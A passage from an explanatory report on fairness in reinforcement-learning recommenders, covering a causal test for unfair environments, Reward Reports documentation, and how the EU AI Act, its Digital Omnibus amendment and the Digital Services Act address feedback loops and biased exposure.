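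An environment can also be unfair in how it changes people's circumstances. If the same exposure builds a larger audience for group 1, that advantage will look like inherited inequality in the next round. The method therefore applies its formula to the next state as well as the reward.

Deng and colleagues tested the formula in simulations of a system that sends help to two areas with problems such as rat infestations. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment treated both areas alike, and grew as the researchers gave one area a larger advantage. They also built the test into an RL planner, which greatly reduced the long-run gap while only slightly reducing reward. The planner may treat the groups differently to compensate for an unfair environment, but in a fair one it treats them alike once their circumstances are nearly equal.

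These experiments did not include a recommender. The formula also works only if the state includes everything relevant. If group 1 also had better cameras and the state left this out, the formula would wrongly count the cameras' effect as prejudice.

### Reward Reports

Auditors also need a record of what the system was optimising and when that changed, so that they can trace a gap to a decision. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) describe Reward Reports, a form of documentation for this purpose. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) explains that they complement datasheets, which document data sets, and model cards, which document trained models.

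The proposal distinguishes three kinds of feedback:

- **Control feedback** is the system's reaction to the current state. A video app that switches to music after a user skips two news clips is using control feedback.
- **Behavioural feedback** changes the policy itself. The app learns from many users' skips and starts recommending less news.
- **Exogenous feedback** passes through the world outside the system's formal model. In Lambert and colleagues' example, a news recommender rewards clicks, so editors start writing clickbait headlines.

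Engineers can look for the first two kinds of feedback in the system's code and logs. Exogenous feedback is harder to predict, and the reward function doesn't account for the harm it causes. This is why Lambert and colleagues want developers to keep documenting how the system and its surroundings change.

A Reward Report describes the system, the purpose of the optimisation, the people the system affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance plans, and ends with a log of changes. For a video app, engineers might record that the reward is watch time, that the discount factor is 0.95, and that they will review the reward if the number of active creators in any language falls by 5%. If they later raised the discount factor to 0.99, they would log the date and reason so that an auditor could check whether exposure changed afterwards.

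There is little evidence that companies use these reports. Lambert and colleagues created their own examples as illustrations, covering the history of the MovieLens recommender, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical system for self-driving cars. A company might hesitate to publish details of its reward because creators could use them to manipulate the rankings.

### The EU's AI Act

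The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in Article 15(4), which applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. In a recital explaining the law's purpose, the European Union also calls monitoring after release key to managing the risks of systems that keep learning.

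This wording fits a job recommender that retrains on its own users' clicks. It fits less well if a company trains a policy offline and then stops updating it, because the policy no longer learns. Such a policy may still concentrate exposure on a few employers or candidates.

Few recommenders count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses omits ordinary music and video feeds but includes systems for recruitment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list mentions placing targeted job advertisements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the recruitment category also covers job-matching and candidate-ranking systems that significantly influence selection, even if they don't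 determine the outcome. A service like Wantedly Visit would therefore probably qualify if it operated in the EU.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then can also benefit from a grace period.

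The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes it easier to test for bias. Its new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. This also applies to systems that are not high-risk, and the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. A video app could therefore use such data to check for unfair feedback loops, though the article does not require this for systems that are not high-risk.

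Under these conditions, companies must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they may not give other parties access to the sensitive data. They must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This could make long-term testing difficult, because a company that has deleted the data may be unable to check whether its correction lasts.

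### The Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers ordinary feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. This gives users a choice but does not guarantee fair exposure. A list that shows everyone the most popular songs first could comply, although such a list made success more unequal in Salganik, Dodds and Watts's music experiment.

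Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant to fairness. They require these very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and to take measures to reduce those risks. The assessment must consider the design of recommenders, and the measures can include testing and changing them. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit. The law sets no numerical limit on differences between groups, unlike Meta's US settlement. It also does not require platforms to test recommenders over repeated rounds of retraining.
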